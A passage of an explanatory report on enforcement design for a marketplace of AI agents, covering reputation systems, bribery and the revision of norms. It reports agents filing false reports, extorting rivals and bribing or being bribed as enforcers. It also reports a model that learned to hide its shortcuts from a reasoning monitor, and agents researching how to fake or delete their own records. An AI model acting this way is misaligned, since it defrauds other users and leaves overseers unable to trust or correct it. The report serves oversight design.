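| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

With escalating weights, triggering one check takes four agents that have each had two reports rejected, whereas with equal weights it takes only two.

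The formula also shows how much laundering each version allows. An agent that files 100 reports and wants to keep its reputation at 0.67 or above can make 33 of them false with equal weights. With a fixed weight of 3 for every rejected report, it could make 14 false. With escalating weights, it can make only five false and the other 95 must be accurate, which is quite a good result for the marketplace.

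However, escalation also harms honest agents that file many reports. Ye and Steinhardt prove that an agent's reputation sinks towards zero if the checker rejects any steady share of its reports, however small. They present this as protection against abusers, but it applies equally to an honest agent that is sometimes wrong or misjudged. If the checker rejects 5% of such an agent's reports, its reputation is 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. Runs of 15 rounds are too short for this to matter much, but a large buyer in the marketplace could file 1,000 reports in a few years. The marketplace could let rejected reports expire after a year. An abuser could then wait for its record to clear, but it would have to wait a long time between attempts.

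### How the five versions performed

Ye and Steinhardt scored each version by comparing the share of violators it removed with the share of compliant agents it removed. A score of 1 means the version did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The 12 settings combined three environments with four kinds of misaligned agent (one fine-tuned and three prompted).

| Version | Marketing, fine-tuned agents | Chatbots, fine-tuned agents | Fishing, fine-tuned agents | Lowest of 12 settings | Highest of 12 settings |
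|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Punish rejected reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reputation, equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Reputation, escalating weights | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Escalating weights came first in four settings and second in seven. Punishing rejected reporters came first in five, but it also had the lowest score of all. It works best when abusers file false reports constantly, because each rejection then exposes an abuser. It scored 6.83 with chatbots explicitly told to abuse reports. When abuse is less frequent, a larger share of rejected reports come from honest agents. In the marketing environment with the mildest prompt, it removed about as many violators as escalating weights did, but about twice the share of compliant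 agents.

Punishing rejected reporters scored slightly higher than escalating weights on average over the 12 settings, at 3.0 compared with 2.8. But escalating weights never did badly, which favours them because designers usually don't know in advance what kind of abusers they will face. Escalating weights also needed less checking than the check-first version in eight of the 12 settings.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Ye and Steinhardt ran each setting eight times. When they retested escalating weights with four runs, the score for fine-tuned agents in marketing was 3.40 instead of 2.76. That change is larger than the gap between escalating and equal weights in the same column of the table.

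A more basic weakness is that a language model, GPT-5 mini, was used to classify which agents had broken a norm, and therefore which reports were false. Ye and Steinhardt compared its classifications with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4. The two matched for 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the environment, but GPT-5 mini missed 20% to 24% of the agents that GPT-5.4 classified as violators. Some of the "false" reports were therefore probably accurate. Both models could also be wrong where their classifications match.

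The scoring may underrate the version that punishes agents whose reports are rejected. The marketing norms all concern advertisements, so an agent that advertises honestly but files false reports can count as compliant. Removing such an agent then counts as a mistake, although doing so might benefit a real marketplace.

Removed agents also could not return. In a marketplace with free accounts, a seller with a reputation of 0.17 could open a new account and start again at 0.67. Reputations for both reporters and sellers therefore need to be tied to lasting identities. Nobody attacked the checker either, for example by writing reasons designed to mislead it.

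### What a rejected report should cost

If the marketplace weights reports by the reporter's reputation, an agent that files false reports loses only influence. The marketplace could also charge for rejected reports, which is milder than removing the reporter. The charge has to deter false reports without deterring honest ones.

Suppose an agent gains 100 credits by getting a competitor removed, investigators wrongly uphold 5% of false reports, and the marketplace pays 4 credits for each upheld report. A false report then earns the agent an average of 0.05 × 104 = 5.2 credits. If the marketplace charges 6 credits for each rejected report, a false report also costs the agent an average of 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 credits, for an average net loss of 0.5 credits.

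But the new charge also makes honest reporting unprofitable. The honest rival from the earlier example gains only 0.4 credits per report with the 4-credit reward, and the charge costs it an average of 0.6 credits because 10% of its reports fail. With a 5-credit reward, it would gain 0.7 credits per report after the charge, while a false report would still lose about 0.45. If investigators wrongly upheld 10% of false reports, however, the charge would have to be almost 12 credits and the reward would have to rise again. Better investigation is therefore worth paying for even when false reports are rare.

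### When the enforcer takes bribes

None of these measures helps if the enforcer is corrupt. Baltaji and Varshney studied bribery in 4,320 public goods games, each with five players and 15 rounds. Every player received 10 points per round, and each point put into the common pot gave every player 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points, depending on the game. One player was the leader throughout and could fine the others. In some games, players could offer the leader points with a private note. The leader could accept the points and still fine the player who offered them.

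In each game, all the players ran on the same model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. The table gives the average fines that GPT-5.6 Luna leaders imposed on players who contributed nothing in games with private offers.

| Leader's instructions | Fine without an offer | Fine with an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Also maximise the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
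| Put the group's earnings first if the two conflict | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Such leniency can undo deterrence. When each point in the pot pays 0.5 points to every player, a player who contributes all 10 points loses 5 overall. An average fine of 7.7 points for contributing nothing is therefore enough to make contributing worthwhile. But if the player can pay the leader one point and expect a fine of 1.8, contributing nothing costs only 2.8 points, less than the 5 lost by contributing.

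Players chose whether to make offers, so part of the difference in fines may have other causes. But the pattern held under all three instructions, and allowing payments reduced the earnings of GPT-5.6 Luna groups by 5.5% to 8.4%. After a player contributed nothing, made an offer and escaped a fine, it did the same again in 75% to 83% of cases.

Baltaji and Varshney then tested whether openness would help by letting all players in half of the games see everyone's past contributions, the offers to the leader, which offers the leader accepted, and the fines. In these games, allowing payments reduced the earnings of GPT-5.6 Luna groups by 8.4% to 20.2%, more than when the information was private.

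Openness did the most harm when the researchers added a scripted player that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. It then reduced group earnings by 15.2% under leaders told only to maximise their own earnings, and by 12.4% under those told to maximise the group's as well. Under leaders who put the group first, earnings fell by 3.5%, which could be due to chance. The other players' offers to the leader rose at least ninefold under all three instructions. They could see that a player was offering the leader points while contributing nothing, and many of them did the same.

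In Claude Haiku 5.5 groups, members hardly ever offered bribes, but leaders often fined too much. Fines destroy points, and the scripted player never changed its behaviour however often the leader fined it. Publishing the records in these games reduced group earnings by 4.5% to 8.6%.

These results don't show that openness is generally harmful. The players could see that a leader was corrupt but could not replace the leader or overturn a fine. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, organisations that could check the records themselves stopped a cheating host. Baltaji and Varshney also disclosed all the information together, so they can't tell whether players reacted to the bribes or to seeing others contribute nothing. Without the scripted player, openness raised earnings by 9.1% in Claude groups whose leaders put the group first.

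The marketplace runs the accounts, so it can prevent some bribery by blocking payments from sellers to the enforcers who judge them. Sellers can still pay bribes elsewhere, but if the marketplace assigns cases at random, they won't know whom to bribe. If it also rechecks one decision in ten, an enforcer that has taken 20 bribes has an 88% chance of having at least one of those decisions reviewed. The reviewer must be able to reverse the decision and replace the enforcer.

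### When punishment teaches concealment

An agent can reduce its expected fine by breaking the norm less often or by making violations harder to detect. With a fine of 188 credits, a seller who gains 40 credits from a false claim faces an expected fine of about 42, so the claim is unprofitable. If vaguer wording halves the chance of detection, the expected fine falls to 21 credits and the seller makes a profit of 19. Doubling the fine would make this claim unprofitable again, but it would also double what the seller could save by making the claim even harder to detect.

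Criminologists call it "restrictive deterrence" when the threat of punishment leads offenders to offend more carefully or less often instead of stopping. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) likens this to experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful to monitors. It also mentions displacement, in which offenders who are blocked from one route find another.

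Google came across an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning getting a high score without doing the task as intended, also applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The run was small, and no production model came out of it.

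During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that only counted mentions would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

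This happened in training, which adjusts the model's internal settings many times, each time favouring whatever avoided the penalty. A fine from the marketplace at run time does not change those settings, so one fine gives no reason to expect the same effect. The experiments with sanctions also showed that some agents hardly react to punishment at all.

A similar effect can still arise when operators replace agents that receive fines. Suppose 100 seller agents make false claims. Ninety use plain wording, which audits catch 22.5% of the time, and ten use evasive wording, which audits catch 5% of the time. Each operator replaces its agent with an honest one after the first fine. After ten listings each, about seven of the plain agents and six of the evasive ones remain, so the evasive share is 46%. After 20 listings, it is 87%. The share rises without any agent learning, because audits catch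 the evasive agents less often. Enforcement has still removed about 96 of the 100 dishonest agents, which leaves the marketplace much better off, but the detector may not work as well on the remaining four.

Some agents also try to conceal their actions before anyone has punished them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that these agents did extensive research on how to fake, edit or delete their own records. They wrongly believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

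The marketplace can reduce the incentive to hide by not punishing agents for what they disclose voluntarily. For example, if sellers let it read their agents' reasoning, it should use this to find and correct problems, and base fines on the listings and products. Google gives the training run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The marketplace should also examine some jackets only to measure how many claims are false. If it fines no one for the results, sellers have no reason to adapt to this check. Such independent checks matter more as AI systems become harder to monitor, the trend that the UK AI Security Institute reported.

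### Warning signs

Agents that abuse enforcement often leave traces in the records. The misaligned agents in Ye and Steinhardt's marketing environment singled out rivals with similar products. A few sent private messages threatening competitors or asking other agents to report a third party. The marketplace can look for such patterns without access to any agent's reasoning. Each pattern can also have an innocent cause, so it should lead to a review before any sanction.

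| Warning sign | Possible abuse | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A seller reports almost only its direct competitors | False reports to remove rivals | Sellers see their competitors' listings most often |
| A seller keeps reporting the same target after rejections | Repeated attempts to get past the checker | The target is still breaking the norm |
| Many accounts report one seller within an hour | A coordinated attack, or one operator with many accounts | A faulty batch reached many buyers on the same day |
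| Agents threaten others with reports | Extortion | A fair warning before a complaint |
| An enforcer fines some sellers much less for the same violation | Bribery | Those sellers had good excuses |
| An agent tries to edit or delete activity records | Destruction of evidence | Its operator is repairing a fault |
| Flags fall, but random checks find as many false claims as before | Concealment | An update has made the detector worse |

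The marketplace needs a regular random sample to notice the last sign. Examining 20 jackets a day takes five hours and covers about 600 a month. If 2% of listings are false, the sample contains about 12 false ones. Suppose flags then fall by two thirds. If sellers have become more honest, the next month's sample should contain about four false listings. If they have only become harder to catch, it should still contain about 12. A fall from 12 to nine could easily be chance, so detecting smaller changes takes a larger sample or several months of data.

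## Revising norms and sanctions from the cases that arise

The marketplace began with one norm, "the product that arrives must match its listing", and a fine based on an estimate of how much a seller earns from a false claim. At ten complaints a day, it has judged about 900 cases after three months. It can use these cases to correct the fine, write precise rules for common problems and drop norms that do no good. Its designers can therefore start with a rough specification, but they have to decide at the outset what to record.

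### What to record

For each case, the marketplace should log:

- the version of the norm that applied
- what the seller did and in what circumstances, such as the season and the type of product
- the verdict, the reasons for it and any excuse
- the sanction, and whether the seller broke the norm again
- what happened to the buyer

It also needs the same information about a random sample of orders in which sellers obeyed. Suppose a norm requires a test certificate for waterproof jackets, and leaks are found in 10 of 100 jackets sold without a certificate and 40 of 400 sold with one. The rate is 10% in both groups, so the certificates make no difference. With only a log of violations, the 10 leaking jackets would make the norm look useful.

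*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a working example of such records. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental scientific journal for AI research agents. The journal keeps its rules in a versioned, machine-readable file and publishes a log of activities and decisions.

### Adjusting a fine from observed behaviour

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020), in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, automated the comparison between obeying and breaking a norm, and used the result to change fines. They simulated a two-lane ring road with 40 or 80 cars, sometimes with an obstacle in the outer lane. The city council has two objectives, short trips and few halted cars. It sets a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars, each with a fine of 0 to 3 units. The system then repeats four steps:

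1. Observe. The system records whether cars obey each norm and whether the council's objectives are met. It keeps separate records for each context, such as dense traffic without an obstacle.
2. Estimate whether obedience helps. A Bayesian network, which is a statistical model of how the probability of one event depends on others, learns from these records. If O means that both objectives are met and c is the context, obeying a norm helps when P(O | obeyed, c) > P(O | violated, c).
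3. Estimate what agents would pay. Some cars would pay up to 2 units to break a norm, some up to 1, and some nothing. The system uses this to calculate the largest share of cars that could have a reason to break the norm at each fine. In a population with equal numbers of the four types of car, it is 100% at a fine of 0, 50% at 1, 25% at 2 and zero at 3.
4. Change the fines. If the objectives are met too rarely, the system takes the context with the worst results and looks for the nearest untried pair of fines that should move violations in the right direction.

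A revision may need to raise a fine or lower it. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that a system can miss its objectives even when every agent obeys its norms, because a norm can be useless or even harmful. In that case the system lowers the fine, possibly to zero.

They compared six strategies for deciding which violations to reduce or increase. Each of 12 experiments combined one of three populations of cars with one of four pairs of norms. Of the 256 ways to set the fines across two contexts, between 3 and 96 met the target. The table gives the average number of revisions needed to find a good setting.

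| Strategy | How it chooses | All 12 experiments | Hardest (3 good settings) | Easiest (96 good settings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive synergy | Asks for each norm separately whether obeying it helps | 7.5 | 20.6 | 1.4 |
| Combined synergy | Looks for the best combination of obeyed and broken norms | 9.3 | 38.4 | 1.4 |
| Naive sensitivity analysis | Calculates how far violations of each norm must change if the others stay the same | 11.5 | 52.3 | 1.4 |
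| n-CPT sensitivity analysis | Calculates the changes for all norms together | 6.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 |
| Synergy+MLE | Adds to combined synergy which norms cars usually break when the objectives fail | 9.2 | 36.0 | 1.2 |
| State-based | Also considers overall obedience and success, and revises only one group of norms at a time | 6.8 | 32.8 | 1.1 |
| Random choice | Tries untested settings at random | 18.8 | 63.3 | 1.6 |

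The last row is calculated rather than taken from an experiment. If K of the 256 settings are good, random choice needs an average of 257/(K + 1) − 1 revisions. Dell'Anna and colleagues write that a random search would explore 98.8% of the settings on average in the hardest experiment, but that is the worst case, and the average is about 25%. Their strategies are clearly better than random choice when good settings are rare, but have little advantage when good settings are common.

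The n-CPT strategy has a good average because of its results in the two hardest experiments. In the other ten, it needed 5.4 revisions on average, while the much simpler naive synergy needed 3.6. A designer who doesn't know how rare good settings are might still prefer n-CPT, because a bad search can take a very long time. If the marketplace needed a month to measure the effect of each change, 12 revisions would take a year, and n-CPT needed 162 in its worst run.

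The simulation also made the problem easier than it would be in a marketplace, because the monitor made no mistakes, the system had exact information about what each type of car would pay, and the cars' preferences never changed. Dell'Anna and colleagues revised only the fines, though they say that the norm itself sometimes has to change.

Step 2 can also mislead because it measures association, which may not be causal. Late parcels and complaints about damage might both rise in December because couriers are overloaded, and the marketplace could wrongly conclude that late shipping causes damage. Treating December as a separate context solves this problem, but only if someone recognises that December matters. The marketplace could get more reliable evidence by charging randomly chosen operators a different fine and comparing the results.

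### Creating a norm when a conflict occurs

A system can also start with no norms. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) presents IRON, a program that writes norms while agents are running. In the paper's traffic example, when two cars collide at a junction, IRON uses what a car could see just before the collision to create a norm for that situation, such as "stop if there is a car to your left heading right".

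IRON then scores each norm on whether cars that follow it avoid conflicts (effectiveness) and whether cars that break it get into conflicts (necessity). When a norm scores badly, IRON deactivates it but keeps it on file. IRON also merges norms. If one norm requires a car to stop when there are cars to its left, in front and to its right, and another requires it to stop when there are cars only to its left and in front, IRON can replace both with a single norm that ignores the right. If the merged norm does badly, IRON splits it again. Morales and colleagues report that, even at violation rates of up to 50%, IRON still finds effective norms.

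IRON uses violations as part of its evidence. If cars often break a norm without colliding, the norm is probably unnecessary. A gate that made violations impossible would remove this evidence, so designers who block an action find it harder to discover that the block was unnecessary.

IRON's designers still have to define a conflict and list what cars can perceive. Software can detect a collision much more easily than it can detect that a jacket leaks. Researchers later ran IRON on simulated online communities, where users' complaints about content replaced collisions as the sign of a conflict. The marketplace could also use complaints this way, but then false complaints could create norms as well as trigger sanctions.

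Finding the best norm from records can also be computationally hard. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-complete, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reports the same result for finding the smallest change to an existing norm. This is a good reason to use a method like IRON's, which improves norms gradually without guaranteeing the best possible set.

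Language models can write norms in ordinary words, which might suit product claims better than IRON's fixed vocabulary. In CRSEC, a 2024 framework described by Chowdhury and colleagues, agents create, spread, evaluate and comply with norms, and these norms reduced conflicts between them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which agents developed norms through conversation, including norms about punishing others. But the enforcement records may not support a norm that agents agree on in conversation. The marketplace would instead need a model that drafts rules from judged cases. These rules could be too narrow, as some of o1's rules for AgentSpec were.

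### Turning a cluster of cases into a rule

Suppose 180 of the marketplace's 900 cases concern jackets that sellers called "rain-ready". Adjudicators applied the general standard and upheld 150 of these complaints. Since the same question comes up twice a day, the marketplace drafts a rule: "A seller may call a jacket rain-ready only if the listing includes a certificate that the jacket kept out 30 minutes of rain."

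Before adopting the rule, the marketplace applies it to the 180 old cases. The rule catches all 150 misleading listings, because none had a certificate. But nine of the 30 honest listings had no certificate either, so the rule would also have punished nine sellers whose jackets were waterproof. The marketplace therefore gives sellers three days to supply a missing certificate before it fines them.

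Drafting, testing and announcing the rule takes 20 hours. If each of the 150 operators spends six minutes reading it, that adds 15 hours. Judging a case under the standard takes 0.25 hours, and checking for a certificate takes 0.01 hours. The rule therefore pays for itself after

(20 + 15) / (0.25 − 0.01) ≈ 146 cases,

or 73 days at two cases a day. The detailed rule on all product claims would have taken 400 hours to write. If the new rule is clear enough to prevent most disputes, fewer than 146 cases may ever arise, but each dispute it prevents saves the whole quarter of an hour.

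The old cases aren't a complete test of the rule, because they all began with a complaint. Sellers of good jackets without certificates may have had no complaints, and the rule would make them pay for tests. The marketplace should therefore also examine a random sample of "rain-ready" listings. It should also hold back some old cases while drafting the rule and use them only for testing. Otherwise the rule may fit the cases its author has read but fail on new ones.

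The general standard should stay in force, because sellers will probably move on to "storm-friendly".

### Letting agents amend the rules

In the examples so far, the marketplace or its software has made all the changes. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) proposes letting the agents themselves influence which norms a system creates. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) goes further and lets agents vote on the rules while the system runs.

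In Artikis's example, agents share a processor, and a chair decides who may use it. The agents can change three parts of the rules: how the chair picks the next user (four options), how many times in a row the same agent may be picked (three options), and whether users must keep to the purpose they declared (two options). This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible rulebooks. The designers can check all of them in advance with automated reasoning software and prevent agents from proposing a rulebook that contradicts itself.

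An agent proposes a change to the rules, and another has to second it. The change takes effect if nobody objects. Otherwise, the agents debate it and vote. They can also vote on what majority these votes require. To keep changes reasonable, a new rulebook must not differ too much from the current one, and it must either reach a minimum expected benefit for the system or improve on the current rules.

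Artikis shows how this can go wrong in an example run with six agents and a chair. The processor goes to whoever asked first, and changing that rule takes a 75% majority. Two agents further down the queue would prefer a random draw. They first propose lowering the required majority to more than half, and five of the six agents agree. One of the two then proposes the random draw. This breaks the rule on expected benefit, so the proposer receives a sanction and loses its vote. The proposal still goes to a vote and passes by three to two, a 60% majority that would not have been enough under the original rule. The other of the two then gets the processor.

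The limit on expected benefit failed because the system punished agents for proposing harmful rulebooks but did not block the rulebooks themselves, as it did with contradictory ones. A designer could block both kinds, provided that the estimates of benefit are reliable. It would also help to keep the majority needed for changing the voting rules fixed, and to delay any change until the current queue has cleared, so that the agents that proposed it cannot benefit immediately.

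In the marketplace, each operator should have one vote, no matter how many accounts it has. Even then, a small group may have influence beyond its share of the votes. Chowdhury and colleagues cite work by Ashery and colleagues (2025) in which minorities shifted the conventions of large groups of language-model agents.

### What can go wrong with revision

Learning from cases means that somebody has to suffer each unforeseen harm first. In the "rain-ready" example, 150 buyers received misleading listings before the marketplace wrote its rule. They could still get refunds because the general standard applied from the first case. A system that starts with no norms, as IRON can, has no norm to apply in the first victim's case. Even a good standard can't undo irreversible harm. Records of failed attempts and tests in simulated markets can reveal some of these harms without a victim, but only if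 somebody examines them before an attempt succeeds.

Frequent changes also make rules harder to follow. Haynes, Luck and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering the emergence of norms*, note that while a norm is changing, people may not know whether others expect them to follow the old version or the new one. In *NormGym* (2026), language-model agents had to work out the norms of an unfamiliar community by interacting with others. They learned from their own violations, but not from other agents' violations or compliance. Training them to predict which actions were permissible for themselves and for others helped somewhat.

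If seller agents behave the same way, punishing one seller under a new rule will teach the others little. With 150 operators, the marketplace might see 150 first violations that a direct notice could have prevented. A published list of fines with reasons may work better than the evidence in *NormGym*, since it states the norm explicitly. Sending every operator the new text and a starting date is still safer. If operators spend a total of 15 hours reading each change, they will spend 780 hours a year on weekly changes but only 60 on quarterly ones.

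Whoever controls a revision can also use it for their own benefit. In one of the ring road's populations, three quarters of the cars will pay 2 units to break a norm. At a fine of 1, up to 84 of every 100 cars have a reason to break it, so fines could bring in 84 units. At 2, 75 cars could pay a total of 150 units. At 3, no car would break the norm and the council would collect nothing. A council that wanted obedience would choose 3, but one that wanted money would choose 2 and leave most drivers breaking the norm. The marketplace's objectives should therefore exclude income from fines, and the people who set fines should not have a budget that depends on them.

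Finally, frequent violations may mean that the norm is bad. Suppose 60% of sellers miss a two-day shipping deadline. Raising the fine would be a mistake if buyers are just as happy with parcels that leave on the fourth day. The state-based strategy of Dell'Anna and colleagues distinguishes four situations, which suggest different questions for the marketplace:

| | Buyers are satisfied | Buyers are not satisfied |
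|---|---|---|
| Most sellers obey | Keep the norm, unless obeying it is expensive | Does the norm address the wrong problem? |
| Most sellers break the norm | Is the norm unnecessary? | Are buyers better off when sellers obey? If so, enforce it better. If not, change it. |

The violation rate alone is not enough to answer any of these questions. Sellers could also break a norm on purpose to make it look unworkable, so the marketplace should check whether a few large operators account for most violations. Open protest can be a reason to review a norm, but it does not prove that the norm is bad.

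### Approving and checking a change

Haynes and colleagues summarise the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's argument that a legal system needs a "rule of change" specifying how its laws may change. Törnberg argues that people must keep authority over what a population of AI agents is for and which risks are acceptable, and must answer to those affected. He also recommends independent appeals. Experiments can show whether agents pursue a given objective, but not whether the objective is legitimate.

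The marketplace could divide decisions according to how much they can change:

| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| A fine or audit rate, within published limits | Software, with a regular review by a person |
| A precise rule based on judged cases | A person who neither drafted the rule nor judges cases under it |
| An objective, a limit on fines or the procedure for changes | The marketplace's owners, after hearing buyers and sellers |

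A new rule should then pass several checks before it takes full effect:

1. Compare it with the existing norms, to make sure that no seller has to break one norm to obey another.
2. Apply it to old cases that its author has not seen, and to a random sample of listings.
3. Run it silently. The software records whom it would have fined, but fines nobody. If it wrongly flags none of 300 honest listings, the true rate of wrong flags is probably below 1%.
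4. Introduce it for a random half of operators, and compare the harm to buyers in the two halves.
5. Set a date on which the rule expires unless somebody renews it.

Törnberg suggests comparing matched populations of AI agents that differ only in their rules. The marketplace could do this before the fourth step to find some loopholes without exposing buyers to them. Törnberg presents this as a research programme and reports no results yet, so a simulated trial should not replace the real one.

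When the marketplace repeals a rule, it also has to decide what happens to the fines already imposed. Artikis mentions formal models that distinguish between removing a norm along with all its past effects and removing it only for the future. If the marketplace repeals the certificate rule because a new fabric has made testing unnecessary, the old fines can stand. If it repeals the rule because the tests never detected leaks, it should refund the fines and delete the violations from sellers' records, since those violations would otherwise bring the sellers closer to suspension.
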